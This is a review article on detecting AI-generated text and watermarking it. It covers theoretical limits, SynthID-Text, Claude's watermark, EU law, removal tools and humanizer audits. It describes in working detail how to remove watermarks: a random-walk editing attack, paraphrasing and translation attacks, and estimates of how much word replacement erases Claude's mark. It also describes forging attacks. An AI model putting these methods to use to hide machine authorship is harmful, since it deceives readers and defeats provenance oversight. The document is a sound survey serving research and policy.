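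| TV | Highest AUROC | Highest TPR at 1% FPR | Lowest error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 59.5% | 11% | 45% |
| 0.3 | 75.5% | 31% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 51% | 25% |
| 0.89 | 99.4% | 90% | 5.5% |

To catch 90% of machine texts at a false positive rate of 1%, a detector therefore needs two kinds of writing that hardly overlap.

The best detector, which compares how probable the text is under each source, often falls short of the AUROC limit. At one threshold its TPR exceeds its FPR by the full TV, which guarantees only an AUROC of at least (1 + TV)/2. At a TV of 0.3, the best AUROC is therefore between 65% and the limit of 75.5%.

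Nobody can measure the TV distance for real writing, because there are far too many possible texts. Sadasivan and colleagues expect it to shrink as models improve. It did in their tests on small networks trained on artificial data, and on four sizes of GPT-2 after they merged all tokens into five groups. But merging tokens hides differences, so the GPT-2 figures are only lower bounds, which can fall even if the true distance does not. Newer models may also be no closer to human writing, given the traces of instruction tuning that Xu and colleagues found.

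### When more text helps

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that a detector often has more than one text to judge. If it gets n independent samples from the same source, the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI collections approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows, unless people and the model write identically. In hard cases, the number of samples needed grows with 1/TV², where TV is the distance for single texts.

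Suppose 55% of a bot's posts have some feature that 45% of people's posts have, and nothing else differs. The total variation distance (TV) for a single post is 0.1. A detector that counts the feature needs about 320 posts per account to catch 90% of bots at a false positive rate of 1%. If the TV were 0.05, the detector would need about 1,300 posts. But TV alone doesn't determine how many posts are needed. If one bot post in ten contained a phrase that no person would write, the TV would also be 0.1, but 22 posts would be enough to catch 90% of bots with no false positives.

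Experiments by Chakraborty and colleagues support the general point. When they gave existing detectors longer passages, the AUROC rose from around 50% to about 90%. Paraphrasing lowered performance by roughly 15%, but the detectors still did better on longer passages. Their estimate for the best possible detector, which rises from 58% using single words to 97% using six-word sequences, is less convincing. They had 500 passages of each kind, and most six-word sequences would occur only once in such a sample, so two sets of human texts would also look far apart by this measure.

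Sadasivan and colleagues object that sentences in one document depend on each other and that a teacher can't ask for several essays to check one. Chakraborty and colleagues have a second theorem for dependent samples, which divides a text into topics and requires extra samples for each group of related sentences. However, if all n sentences share one topic, the extra requirement grows in proportion to n. If the dependence is strong enough, it grows faster than n, so no text is long enough to meet it. The theorem therefore doesn't support their conclusion that detection is possible whenever TV is above zero.

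The original bound matters most for a single short text from a model tuned to write like a particular person. The reply applies to an account with hundreds of posts on different subjects, provided they all come from the same source. That assumption fails if the owner writes some of the posts personally.

### What a secret key changes

A watermark can work even if the model writes exactly as people do. Suppose a prompt has 1,024 equally good answers, and both people and the model pick one at random. TV is 0, so no detector can do better than chance. If a secret key instead decides which answer the model gives, someone without the key who sees one answer still can't tell it from a random pick. But the key holder knows which answer to expect, and a person would give that answer only one time in 1,024, so the TV for the key holder is above 0.999.

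Real watermarks favour some tokens rather than fixing the whole answer, so they need longer texts to reach such a distance. Sadasivan and colleagues accept that their bound can be close to 1 for watermarked text. They also prove that the detector needs the key. All models draw their tokens with pseudorandom numbers, which in theory makes even ordinary output very different from human text. But a detector that runs in practical time and doesn't know the seed gains almost nothing from this difference.

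Sadasivan and colleagues prove that the probability of detecting a watermark after machine paraphrasing is at most the probability of detecting it after human paraphrasing, plus the total variation distance between the distributions of the two kinds of paraphrase. They conclude that if a paraphraser writes like certain people, either the detector will falsely flag those people or paraphrasing will remove the watermark. But the people in this comparison are rewriting the same watermarked text, so flagging their versions would not be a false alarm in the usual sense. The theorem shows that a watermark can't survive humanlike machine paraphrasing much better than it survives human paraphrasing, though it could survive both. Kirchenbauer and colleagues could still detect the watermark in long texts that people had rewritten.

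### Why a patient attacker can remove any watermark

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, proved a limit that does apply to watermarks. They call a watermark strong if no attacker with limited computing power can remove it without making the text much worse. A weak watermark survives only specified changes, such as a certain number of edits. Their theorem rules out strong watermarks under two assumptions about the attacker:

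- They can judge whether a new answer to the prompt is at least as good as the original.
- They can make small random changes that have some minimum chance of preserving quality, and a series of such changes can lead from any good answer to any other.

The attacker doesn't have to preserve the meaning. A student who wants to hand in a machine-written essay needs one that would get the same grade, even if it makes different points. The attack is a random walk through the good answers:

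1. Start with the watermarked answer.
2. Change a small part at random, for example by blanking a few words and letting a small model fill the gap.
3. Keep the new version if it is at least as good as the original answer. Otherwise, return to the previous version.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.

After enough steps, the final text no longer depends on the starting text. The changes and quality checks don't use the watermark key, so the final text is also almost independent of the key. The detector therefore flags it no more often than unrelated text, which is the detector's false positive rate. This holds for any watermarking method the provider uses.

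The basic theorem gives a success rate of about (1 − FPR)/2, or 49.5% for a detector with a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%. The rate is halved because the theorem assumes free movement only among answers of at least median quality, and the model's own answer may be worse than that. If free movement also holds at lower quality levels, the success rate approaches 1 − FPR. The number of attempts grows with the time the walk takes to become nearly independent of its starting point, divided by the chance that a change preserves quality. The theorem doesn't give this time for real text.

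Zhang and colleagues defend the second assumption by pointing out that a watermark also needs many good answers to choose from. If a prompt has only one correct answer, the attacker can't switch to another, but the provider can't add a watermark either. They defend the first by arguing that judging a text is no harder than writing it, so better models should help attackers more than defenders. In a thought experiment, the user asks for an answer that also meets an arbitrary numerical condition, which only one good answer is likely to satisfy. A model that could comply would have no room to add a watermark. However, an essay prompt has an astronomical number of good answers, and even a very capable model might never find the right one unless the condition is easy to work backwards from.

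Zhang and colleagues also tried the attack on 200-token news texts by Llama-2-7B. A smaller model, T5-XL, replaced random stretches of text, while a reward model (a network trained to predict which answer people prefer) and other automatic checks rejected bad versions. The average z-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6 for the green list, from 8.2 to 1.5 for Unigram and from 3.5 to 0.7 for a sampling watermark. GPT-4 strongly preferred the watermarked text to text T5-XL had written alone in all 40 comparisons, so the attacker's model was too weak to have written comparable texts itself.

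The attack also did well on longer texts. Beyond 400 tokens, the score of intact green-list text kept rising with length, while the score after the attack levelled off. This weakens the argument that a paraphrased watermark can eventually be detected if the text is long enough.

The evidence that the attacks preserved quality is weaker. GPT-4's average preferences were between −0.07 and −0.09 on a scale from −1 (it always strongly prefers the original) to 1 (it always strongly prefers the attacked version). But slight preferences counted as zero, and the averages cover only successful attacks. In the attacked version of a sample essay about whether beginners or experts contribute more, the beginner "is king" and the word "scholarly" appears three times within a few sentences.

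### How well the assumptions hold

In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested the assumptions on texts by Llama-3.1-70B with three watermarks: the green list, SIR and Adaptive Text Watermark. They changed the texts in seven ways, from replacing single words to rewriting the whole document.

To test whether the walk's result still depends on its starting point, researchers took two answers to the same prompt, ran the attack on one, and asked a language model which answer the result came from. If the starting point no longer mattered, the model could only have guessed. In 4,555 tests, after up to 1,000 word changes or 100 document rewrites, Llama identified the right source 98.8% of the time, and two stronger models resolved the remaining cases. The walk was therefore not close to the state the proof relies on. But an attacker doesn't need to reach that state,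 because a rewritten story can lose its watermark even if its plot still makes the source easy to identify.

Automatic judgements of quality were also unreliable. Human readers compared 795 altered texts with their originals. Measured against their verdicts, the best automatic judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4o, had an F1 score of 77.4%. F1 combines the share of a judge's positive verdicts that are right with the share of positive cases it finds. The cheaper judge that guided the main attacks scored 69.8%. Readers disagreed with about a third of its approvals, so errors can accumulate over hundreds of steps.

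The attack removed 26.1% of watermarks on average across all combinations of watermark and method. The average fell to 10.5% when Harel-Canada and colleagues counted only texts that readers judged at least as good as the original. But an attacker would choose the best method, so the table shows the method that did best for each watermark after the human review.

| Watermark | Best way of making changes | Removed | Removed with quality preserved |
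|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | Refilling six-token gaps | 32.4% | 22.7% |
| Adaptive Text Watermark | Rewriting the document | 45.2% | 18.1% |
| SIR | Rewriting one sentence at a time | 74.7% | 48.6% |

The figures in the last column are uncertain because readers reviewed at most 20 texts per combination. They may also be too low, because some readers will prefer the original even when the two texts are equally good, and each such preference counts as a loss of quality in the study.

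Computing time is another obstacle for the random walk. One document rewrite with DIPPER took 213 seconds, so 100 would take about six hours. This isn't evidence that watermarks are safe, since Diaa and colleagues' trained paraphrasers removed them with little computation.

Harel-Canada and colleagues also doubt that small changes can connect all good answers. To turn a story like *Star Wars* into one like *The Lord of the Rings*, a writer might have to pass through muddled mixtures that fail the quality check. The good answers may then form separate groups that small changes can't connect. The proof would no longer hold, but the attack could still work, because a walk that stays within one group succeeds if most of the texts there carry no watermark. The walk would fail if the watermark covered the whole group, which a meaning-based design might achieve for all versions of the same story.

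### Guarantees against a limited number of edits

The theorem does not rule out weak watermarks. In *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text*, Zhao, Ananth and colleagues (2023) designed one called Unigram and proved how many edits it can survive. Unigram uses the same green list at every position, so changing a word never affects the colour of its neighbours, and neither reordering the text nor the emoji attack changes which of the remaining tokens are green.

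Their theorem limits how far η insertions, deletions or replacements can lower the score of an n-token text. The formula in the paper can't be right as printed, because it lacks a factor of √(γ(1 − γ)) in the denominator. If all 200 tokens of a text are green and γ = 0.5, the score is 14.1. Replacing 100 of them with red tokens lowers it to 0, while the printed formula promises at least 5.3. With the missing factor restored, the limit for a moderate number of edits is

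drop in z ≤ (1 + γ/2)η / √(nγ(1 − γ))

One of the paper's examples of watermarked text has a score of 11.1. A 200-token text with that score would certainly stay above the paper's threshold of 6 after 28 edits, and above the more usual threshold of 4 after 40. This holds even if the attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the green list. Since the score grows with the square root of the text's length, the number of edits the watermark can survive grows in proportion to the length.

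Paraphrasing usually exceeds this number. Even at its mildest setting, DIPPER changes roughly 40 words in a text of this length. Edit distance is also a poor measure of paraphrasing, because moving a 20-token sentence can count as 40 edits even though it leaves the number of green tokens unchanged. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that an unwatermarked model can make many edits and still keep the meaning.

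In practice, Unigram does better than the guarantee, because an ordinary paraphraser doesn't know which words to avoid. After ChatGPT paraphrased 200-token Wikipedia-style texts by LLaMA-7B, the detector caught 86.6% of those watermarked with Unigram and 56.5% of those watermarked with the green list, at a false positive rate of 1%. On answers to Reddit questions, the rates were 44.2% and 32.7%.

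Zhao and colleagues knew that a fixed list is easier to learn, but argued that a practical attack would be difficult and that a provider could change the list from time to time. Rastogi and Pruthi later carried out such an attack with great success. Their result doesn't contradict the theorem, because their paraphraser made more edits than the theorem covers.

The paper's theorem on false positives is too loose to use on a 200-token text. With γ = 0.5, it guarantees a false positive rate of 1% only at a threshold of about 45 or more, but a text of that length can't score above 14.1. Providers still have to set their thresholds using other tests or real human text.

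*Enhancing LLM Watermark Resilience Against Both Scrubbing and Spoofing Attacks* gives a narrower guarantee for its design, SEEK. For a text where every token carries the watermark, its formula gives the probability that a single edit destroys the watermark at a given number of positions, from 0 to h. A paraphraser changes many neighbouring tokens at once, so the formula doesn't give an attacker's total effect.

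### Watermarks that look random without the key

Other guarantees concern what an attacker can learn. According to Zhang and colleagues, the undetectable watermarks that Christ, Gunn and Zamir proposed in 2023 produce text that nobody can distinguish from ordinary output in a practical amount of computing time, averaged over the choice of key, so they don't reduce quality on average. If the same held for large collections of answers under a single key, it would also rule out attacks that count tokens, because any measurable bias would distinguish watermarked text from ordinary output. DITTO's success on some SynthID texts shows why a guarantee that holds only on average over keys isn't enough. Undetectability also doesn't guarantee resistance to removal, since an attacker can rewrite a text without finding the watermark first.

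Pseudorandom codes, which Christ and Gunn introduced in 2024, are meant to add resistance to errors. They produce bit strings that look random to anyone without the key, but the key holder can recognise them even after some bits have changed. The server uses these bits instead of random ones to pick tokens. *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (2025) notes that providers can build such codes from low-density parity checks. Each check is a secret rule about a few of the bits, for example that bits 3, 17 and 40 must add up to an even number.

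The key holder tests many of these rules. Random bits obey each one half the time. If an edit flips each bit independently with probability p, a rule on three bits still holds with probability

(1 + (1 − 2p)³) / 2

With p = 0.2, about 61% of the rules hold, which the detector can easily tell from 50% if there are enough rules. With p = 0.4, only 50.4% hold, and the detector would need a huge number of rules to tell the difference.

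According to the same paper, watermarks built from these codes are robust only to independent changes, which limits their use in practice. A paraphraser's changes are not independent, because it replaces whole phrases and each choice depends on the words around it.

*The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* also proves a more specific limit than the random-walk theorem, which shows only that removal eventually succeeds. Once an attacker has in effect randomised more than half of the encoded bits, no watermark can both remain detectable and avoid flagging unrelated text. Randomising half of the bits changes only about a quarter of them, because a random bit matches the original half the time. The number of words an attacker must replace to do this depends on how the scheme turns words into bits.

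### Signatures that anyone can check

Digital signatures provide the split between private and public keys that Aaronson wanted. Zhang and colleagues mention a 2023 scheme by Fairoze and colleagues that uses rejection sampling to hide a signature in a model's text. A forger with the public key can check signatures but can't produce a valid one for new content, however many watermarked samples they collect, so the learned forgeries that succeeded against green lists would fail.

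An ordinary signature is valid only for the exact content the provider signed, so swapping a few words broke the scheme that Ng and colleagues tested.

*On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) proves that a scheme could combine public checking with resistance to editing if three components existed. It would need a secure signature, a function that summarises the text in a fixed number of bits and gives the same bits after any permitted change, and a way to hide data in finished text so that the data survives the same changes. The provider signs the summary and hides both the summary and the signature in the text. Hiding them alters the text, so the summary must also stay the same after this step. The scheme is robust only to changes that both the summary and the hidden data survive.

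Such a summary is hard to preserve under paraphrasing because every bit must stay the same. SemStamp's 16-bit summaries usually changed, even when the paraphrase covered only one sentence. Shorter summaries are more stable but easier to match. With 16 bits, a forger could expect to find another text with the same summary after about 65,000 tries, and the provider's existing signature would be valid for that text too. The hidden data also takes up a lot of space, as it did in Bileve.

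The paper's definition of unforgeability does not count a text as a forgery if it is a permitted variation of something the provider marked, so it allows piggyback spoofing that stays within the permitted changes. Some such exception is unavoidable. If a detector must accept every text within five edits of a marked one, it must also accept a version with the word "not" inserted. No signature can prevent this, because the forger needs only the genuine mark. A definition of permitted changes based on meaning could exclude that edit, but it would require a summary of the text that stays the same under a complete rewording and changes when a single word reverses the meaning. Liu and colleagues' network does roughly this for sentiment and hate speech, but without a proof.

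## Watermarks and detectors in public use

Most of the watermarks in these experiments and proofs have never been used in a public service. The main exception is SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind built into its Gemini chatbot and described in *Nature* in 2024. Since August 2026, European law has required other providers to mark their text, and Anthropic's Claude models now use a version of SynthID-Text.

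### How SynthID-Text picks a word

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) calls the method tournament sampling. Like Aaronson's scheme, it replaces the random draw that selects each token. The server hashes the preceding four tokens with the secret key and uses the result to give every token in the vocabulary a series of random scores of 0 or 1. Candidate tokens then compete in a knockout tournament, with a different score deciding each round.

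Suppose the model has written "The film was" and four words could follow. A tournament with three rounds needs three scores per word:

| Word | Probability | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| long | 40% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| slow | 30% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| dull | 20% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| grim | 10% | 0 | 0 | 1 |

1. The server draws eight entrants according to the probabilities, so likely words can enter several times. Say it draws "long" and "slow" three times each, and "dull" and "grim" once each.
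2. It pairs the entrants at random, and the word with the higher score for round 1 wins each match. Here "slow" beats "long" twice and "grim" once, while "dull" beats "long".
3. In round 2, "dull" beats one "slow". The other two entries of "slow" meet each other, so "slow" also reaches the final.
4. In the final, "slow" scores 1 and "dull" scores 0, so the server writes "slow". When two different words have the same score, the server picks the winner at random.

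The detector later recomputes the scores of "slow" (1, 0 and 1) and averages them with the scores of all the other tokens. The average is about 0.5 for unwatermarked text and higher for watermarked text.

The tournament leaves the model's probabilities unchanged when averaged over the random scores. Suppose a single round has two entrants, each of which is word A with probability 0.8 or word B with probability 0.2. If both words have the same score, B wins 20% of the time. If only A scores 1, B wins only when both entrants are B, which happens 4% of the time. If only B scores 1, B wins unless both entrants are A, which happens 36% of the time. The four combinations of scores are equally likely, so B wins 20% of the time on average.

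Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 tournament rounds. Actually running a tournament that size would take more than a billion entrants, so the software can calculate its effect on the probabilities instead. Each round leaves less choice for the next, so later rounds add less signal. For the same text length, SynthID-Text was easier to detect than Aaronson's scheme, especially at low temperatures. It slowed generation by 0.57% on a 7-billion-parameter model.

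The server also leaves a token unmarked if the same four tokens have already appeared as context in that answer. This prevents the watermark from pushing the model into loops and partly addresses the repetition problem that *Three Bricks* found in detectors.

The false positive rate depends on which detector the provider runs. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (2026) notes that a simple average of the scores has a p-value that is approximately valid on average across keys. The trained Bayesian detector that providers use has no formula for a p-value, so someone has to measure its false positive rate separately for each key.

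### What 20 million Gemini responses measured

Before the launch, Google sent a random share of Gemini queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to the ordinary one. Across nearly 20 million responses, the watermarked model's thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher and its thumbs-down rate 0.02% lower, but neither difference was statistically significant.

These rates include only the feedback that users chose to give. A thumbs-up also covers the whole answer, so a slightly less apt word would hardly affect it. In a smaller but more detailed test, raters compared watermarked and ordinary answers to 3,000 questions and found no significant difference in grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality.

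404 Media objects that the judges in such tests are data scientists or people who ask AI tools to write for them, rather than people who care about writing. This objection is reasonable for fiction or essays, but less so for everyday questions to a chatbot. The Gemini experiment is strong evidence that ordinary users don't notice the watermark. But it didn't involve any editing or paraphrasing, so despite its size, it isn't evidence that the watermark is robust.

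### Independent paraphrasing tests

*Watermark under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested ten watermarks against the same set of attacks. In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-14B wrote conclusions for academic papers. The table shows detection rates at a false positive rate of 1%. DIPPER ran at two strengths, changing roughly 20% or 40% of the wording.

| Change to the text | Green list | Aaronson's scheme | SynthID-Text |
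|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Synonyms | 88.7% | 98.6% | 91.9% |
| DIPPER, 20% | 66.7% | 64.0% | 65.4% |
| DIPPER, 40% | 48.5% | 56.0% | 49.8% |
| Into French and back | 22.2% | 66.7% | 23.2% |
| Marked text is 10% of a longer document | 0% | 86.4% | 3.9% |

SynthID-Text performed much like the green list throughout. Translating the text into French and back weakened the watermark more than DIPPER did, although Ng and colleagues had found that such round trips barely weaken Unigram. Liang and colleagues also found Unigram hardly affected, with a detection rate of 92.1%. The results probably differ because SynthID-Text needs the same sequences of words to survive translation, while Unigram needs only the individual words.

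Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev (2024), in *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark*, tested longer texts, of about 1,000 tokens, at a stricter false positive rate of 0.1%. Llama-2-7B wrote the texts and DIPPER paraphrased them. An attack succeeded if the paraphrase was good and passed as unwatermarked. DIPPER succeeded more than 90% of the time against SynthID-Text, compared with 2% and 26% against two green-list schemes. SynthID-Text's four-token context caused most of its loss of robustness. DeepMind's own supplementary test had also found that paraphrasing weakened detection, with an AUROC of 0.7 for paraphrased texts of 1,000 tokens.

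The wide context makes the watermark harder to forge. The group's stealing attack produced good forgeries 4% of the time with 30,000 queries and 15% of the time with 90,000. The Bayesian detector cut the 15% to 5%. It is trained on a particular model's watermarked answers and on human text, so it also responds to that model's style, which a forger using another model doesn't reproduce. DITTO's later success on creative writing shows that this resistance has limits.

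A third test, in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (Tamim and Khan, 2026), examined whether a watermark could serve as evidence in court. It used an open implementation of SynthID-Text with Gemma-2-9B, and a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, paraphrased the output. The detector recognised the watermark in only 6 of the 30 originals. Of the 59 paraphrases of those six, 58 lost the mark, so the 98% removal rate rests on six texts. The detector also flagged 10 of 184 paraphrased human texts (5.4%).

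This weak detection of unaltered text contrasts with the 99.8% that Liang and colleagues reported. Tamim and Khan used a fixed threshold with a band of uncertain scores around it, instead of a threshold chosen for a given false positive rate, and 80% of the watermarked texts scored within that band. Their result shows the risk of running the public code with default settings, but it doesn't estimate how well Gemini's own detector performs, since Google runs a different system.

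### What EU law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that machines can detect its origin. *Provenance, Not Proof*, a United Nations University analysis, quotes the Act's requirement that the technical solutions be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". Feasibility depends on the type of content, the cost and the state of the art.

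The clause sets no minimum detection rate and does not require a watermark to survive any particular attack. A provider could therefore comply with a watermark that one paraphrase removes, as long as nothing clearly better is available at a reasonable cost. It is unclear whether the cost of a sentence-level watermark that needs 64 candidates per sentence would count as reasonable.

A Code of Practice explains how providers can meet the duty. According to Anthropic, around 190 organisations signed it in July 2026. UNU reports that the Code exempts texts shorter than 200 tokens, roughly 150 words, because they contain too little signal. The experiments support a limit of about that length for unaltered text. The limit is too low for edited text, since Kirchenbauer and colleagues needed about 800 tokens to recognise passages that students had rewritten.

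The duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for newly launched systems. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* reports that providers had until 2 December to make older ones comply. The Code also covers access to detection, and Anthropic lists regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups as eligible under its commitments.

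Companies that publish AI-generated text on matters of public interest have separate duties. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that ordinary marketing and letters to individual clients don't automatically count as text of this kind.

### Claude's watermark

Anthropic disclosed its watermark in August 2026 through an update to its help pages and explained the method in a longer post on 14 August. The post describes the watermark as a version of SynthID-Text that uses a key and "a few words that come before" to determine each word choice. The watermark carries no information about the user. Anthropic applies it worldwide because the company does not yet have a durable way to limit it to Europe.

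The post says that light editing probably won't remove the mark completely, while a rewrite that replaces every word will. It does not cover most of the ways people revise a text. If Claude's watermark uses the published context of four tokens, each score depends on five consecutive tokens. Replacing 10% of the tokens at random leaves 59% of these sequences intact, and replacing 25% leaves 24%. The text would have to be about three times as long in the first case, and 18 times as long in the second, to give the same expected score as before. The mark may therefore become undetectable long before every word has been replaced. The steep drop that OpenAI reported for textGrain after synonym replacement is consistent with this.

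Anthropic also argues that a text may no longer count as AI-generated once every word has been replaced. This is a fair point when a person rewrites the draft by hand, but it doesn't apply when another model rewrites it.

The signal is weak wherever Claude has little choice of words. Facts, sums and most program code have to be exact, so the mark appears mainly in incidental wording such as code comments. When Claude proofreads a text and copies a correct sentence, nearly all the probability falls on the next word of the original, so every entrant in the tournament is the same word and the copied text carries no signal. Only the corrections can be marked, and there may be too few of them for a detector to find the mark.

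Heavier editing by Claude leaves a watermark, and its translations are watermarked throughout. The detector can't distinguish text Claude wrote from someone else's text that Claude reworked. For example, Axios says a press release that a person drafted might test as machine-made after Claude cleans it up or translates it.

Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the models that carry the mark. The list has grown well beyond the new releases and now includes Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and many older models as far back as Opus 3. The mark may be unreliable on six of the older models, including Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, when a developer changes sampling settings such as the temperature. Barnes & Thornburg write that users of the new models cannot turn the mark off.

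The text watermark has no public detector yet. Anthropic offers a detector in private preview to the kinds of organisation listed under the Code and to selected companies that need it for their own compliance. A university can apply, but an individual student facing an accusation isn't on the list. Anthropic's free public file checker reads signed metadata attached to images and documents, but it can't test pasted text. Stellman (2026) explains in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that companies tightly control detectors and keys. The companies have good reason to do so, because some forging attacks rely on a detector's answers, but the restriction also keeps most people from checking a result that concerns them.

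### Other providers

According to Axios, OpenAI was focusing on marking images and audio when Anthropic made its announcement. OpenAI announced textGrain in October, which *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* describes as a method that biases the choice of tokens with costs derived from the key, within a limit that depends on entropy.

In 2024, Google watermarked text in the Gemini app and website but not in its developer API. Jovanović and colleagues queried the API repeatedly and found no reliable evidence of a watermark, consistent with Google's statements. Google has also released SynthID-Text as open source, and developers can choose whether to turn it on in Hugging Face Transformers, a widely used software library.

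Providers use different keys and methods, so a negative result from one provider's detector doesn't show whether another provider's model wrote the text. Someone who wanted to rule out machine writing would have to query every provider's detector, and each extra test would raise the risk of a false alarm.

### Removal tools that appeared within days

Tools advertised as removing Claude's watermark appeared almost immediately. SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic's Claude update* (2026), published on 13 August, a day before Anthropic's longer explanation, summarises reporting by Bleeping Computer. It describes a GitHub project with more than 4,500 stars, several new web tools and older services for evading AI detectors. Some of the tools were also advertised as working on marks from OpenAI and Gemini.

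Many watermark removal tools only strip metadata or hidden characters. Stripping metadata can remove the signed credentials from an image file, but Claude's text watermark contains no hidden characters, so removing it requires rewriting the text. Guillaume Meyer, who developed a tool called "watermarks-remover", admitted that this part of the tool didn't work yet.

Nobody could check the claims because Anthropic hadn't released a detector. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) made the same observation in September and found that some users called the watermark trivial to remove while others called it impossible to escape. Some tools may still work. In the independent tests, an off-the-shelf paraphraser removed SynthID-Text from many texts, so any tool that really paraphrases will probably weaken Claude's mark too. But a buyer can't tell such a tool from one that does nothing, and SC Media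 warns that installing untested software is a security risk.

### Humanizers and the facts they change

Commercial humanizers rewrite text, mainly to evade detectors that use no watermark. *Humanized but Still True?*, a November 2026 audit by Wang, Zhu and Chen, checked whether specific facts survive the rewriting. It used the October results of a public leaderboard, for which 11 commercial tools had each rewritten 33 machine-written texts, such as essays, business e-mails and news articles. A program compared every number, date, name and quoted phrase with the original.

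Twenty of the source texts contained at least one such item, and each tool changed or dropped at least one in 35% to 65% of those texts. Quoted phrases were changed or dropped most often. Many were sample sentences or terms, not real statements, so rewording them didn't necessarily make the text false. The table therefore counts only numbers and names, which appeared in 19 texts. Its middle column gives the average probability of human authorship that seven commercial detectors assigned to all of each tool's output.

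| Tool | Rated human by detectors | Texts with a changed number or name |
|---|---|---|
| WriteHuman | 96% | 11 of 19 |
| UndetectedGPT | 87% | 4 of 19 |
| HIX Bypass | 77% | 2 of 19 |
| StealthGPT | 60% | 10 of 19 |
| Undetectable AI | 13% | 6 of 19 |

The tool that evaded detection best also changed facts most often, but across all 11 tools the audit found no reliable link between evasion and factual changes. HIX Bypass did fairly well at both evading detection and preserving facts, while Undetectable AI did badly at both. Evading these detectors evidently doesn't require changing the facts, but humanizer users still have to check the output.

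The sample is small, and the checker makes mistakes. A second AI system reviewed a selection of the checker's results, with no human reviewers, and agreed with 26 of 31 reported changes. The checker also misses some errors because it looks for each value anywhere in the text. One tool changed advice to rest two to three days before an event into advice to take it easy the day before, but the checker counted the number 2 as preserved because it appeared in another sentence.

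An open 12-billion-parameter humanizer kept facts better than the commercial tools did. On passages from US federal agencies, it changed a number or name in 6% to 11% of cases, depending on the version. The comparison is only rough because the texts were different.

### False alarms from detectors without a watermark

The leaderboard contains no human texts, so it can't show how often its seven commercial detectors wrongly flag human writing as AI-generated. Platforms already show readers the results of detectors like these. Axios reports that the newsletter service Substack has built in Pangram's detector.

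Wang, Zhu and Chen measured false alarms for one commercial system, a general-purpose model called Jev that returns a probability for each possible answer to a question. They asked it who had written 92 passages of federal prose, machine versions of those passages, and humanized versions of the machine text. With the threshold set at a 50% probability of machine authorship, Jev flagged 91% of the machine versions and 80% of the humanized ones, but also 24% of the human originals. Raising the threshold to reduce false alarms to 5% lowered the detection rate for humanized texts to 57%.

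At the same false positive rate, Fast-DetectGPT caught 20% of the humanized texts, Binoculars 8%, and RADAR 5%, which is no more often than RADAR flagged human texts. On passages rewritten by models from 2026, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars had AUROCs of 0.39 and 0.37, so they usually rated the machine version as the more human of the two.

These machine versions were an unusual test because the researchers had told the models to rewrite human text in a stereotypical AI style, with stock connectives and abstract wording, while keeping all the facts. This may favour a system like Jev, which can recognise such mannerisms, over detectors that rely on word probabilities. In a small pilot on the commercial humanizers' output, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT did about as well as Jev.

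Official prose is also a narrow sample of human writing. Dathathri and colleagues warn that detectors of this kind may flag non-native speakers more often, and the November audit doesn't cover that group. Comparisons that fix the false positive rate at 1% measure how well a detector's scores separate human text from AI text, but not how many people the vendor's default threshold flags.

Layout can also distort such tests. The audit cites Voznyuk and Grabovoy's finding that line breaks alone separate human from machine text in several scientific test sets. When Wang, Zhu and Chen removed the line breaks from their own passages, RADAR's AUROC on humanized text rose from 0.65 to 0.72, while Jev's barely changed.

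### Checking a provider's claims from outside

Outsiders can test a deployed model for a watermark without the key. They ask it many questions that lead to the same few tokens of context and check whether its choice of next token is consistently biased. Jovanović and colleagues looked for a watermark in Gemini this way. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) describes a similar audit of Claude. The audit sampled Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked, in September 2026, and used two older models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5, as unmarked controls.

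In the audit, the researchers could be certain whether a watermark was present only for a small open model they ran themselves. For Claude, they had to rely on Anthropic's statements about which models were watermarked and assume that the controls were not. Anthropic now lists both controls as watermarked, so anyone repeating the comparison will need other control models.

Even a conclusive test of this kind would show only that a bias exists, not how many essays the detector recognises, how many it still recognises after paraphrasing, or how many human texts it flags. Those rates depend on the deployed settings, which, as *Watermarks Without Verification* points out, nobody outside Anthropic can inspect. Anthropic's two pages on the watermark give no detection or false positive rates either. Gemini is also hard to evaluate because it returns a yes or no without a score, so *Watermarking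 Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) had to test the open version of SynthID-Text.

Texts collected from the web can't provide reliable error rates, because nobody knows for certain who wrote them. Wang, Zhu and Chen concede that AI may have helped write even their federal originals from 2026. Auditors need texts of known origin, such as human writing from before language models became common and output they requested directly from a model.

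*Watermarking* (2026) proposes an audit along these lines for Article 50. It would compare a text's score with the scores of texts known to be unmarked and, separately, with those of known marked texts altered in specified ways. Regulators could then set one tolerance for wrongly attributing a text and another for missing a marked one. The first tolerance determines how much human text the audit needs, because the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of unmarked comparison texts. An audit that allows one false attribution in 100,000 therefore needs at least 99,999 of them.
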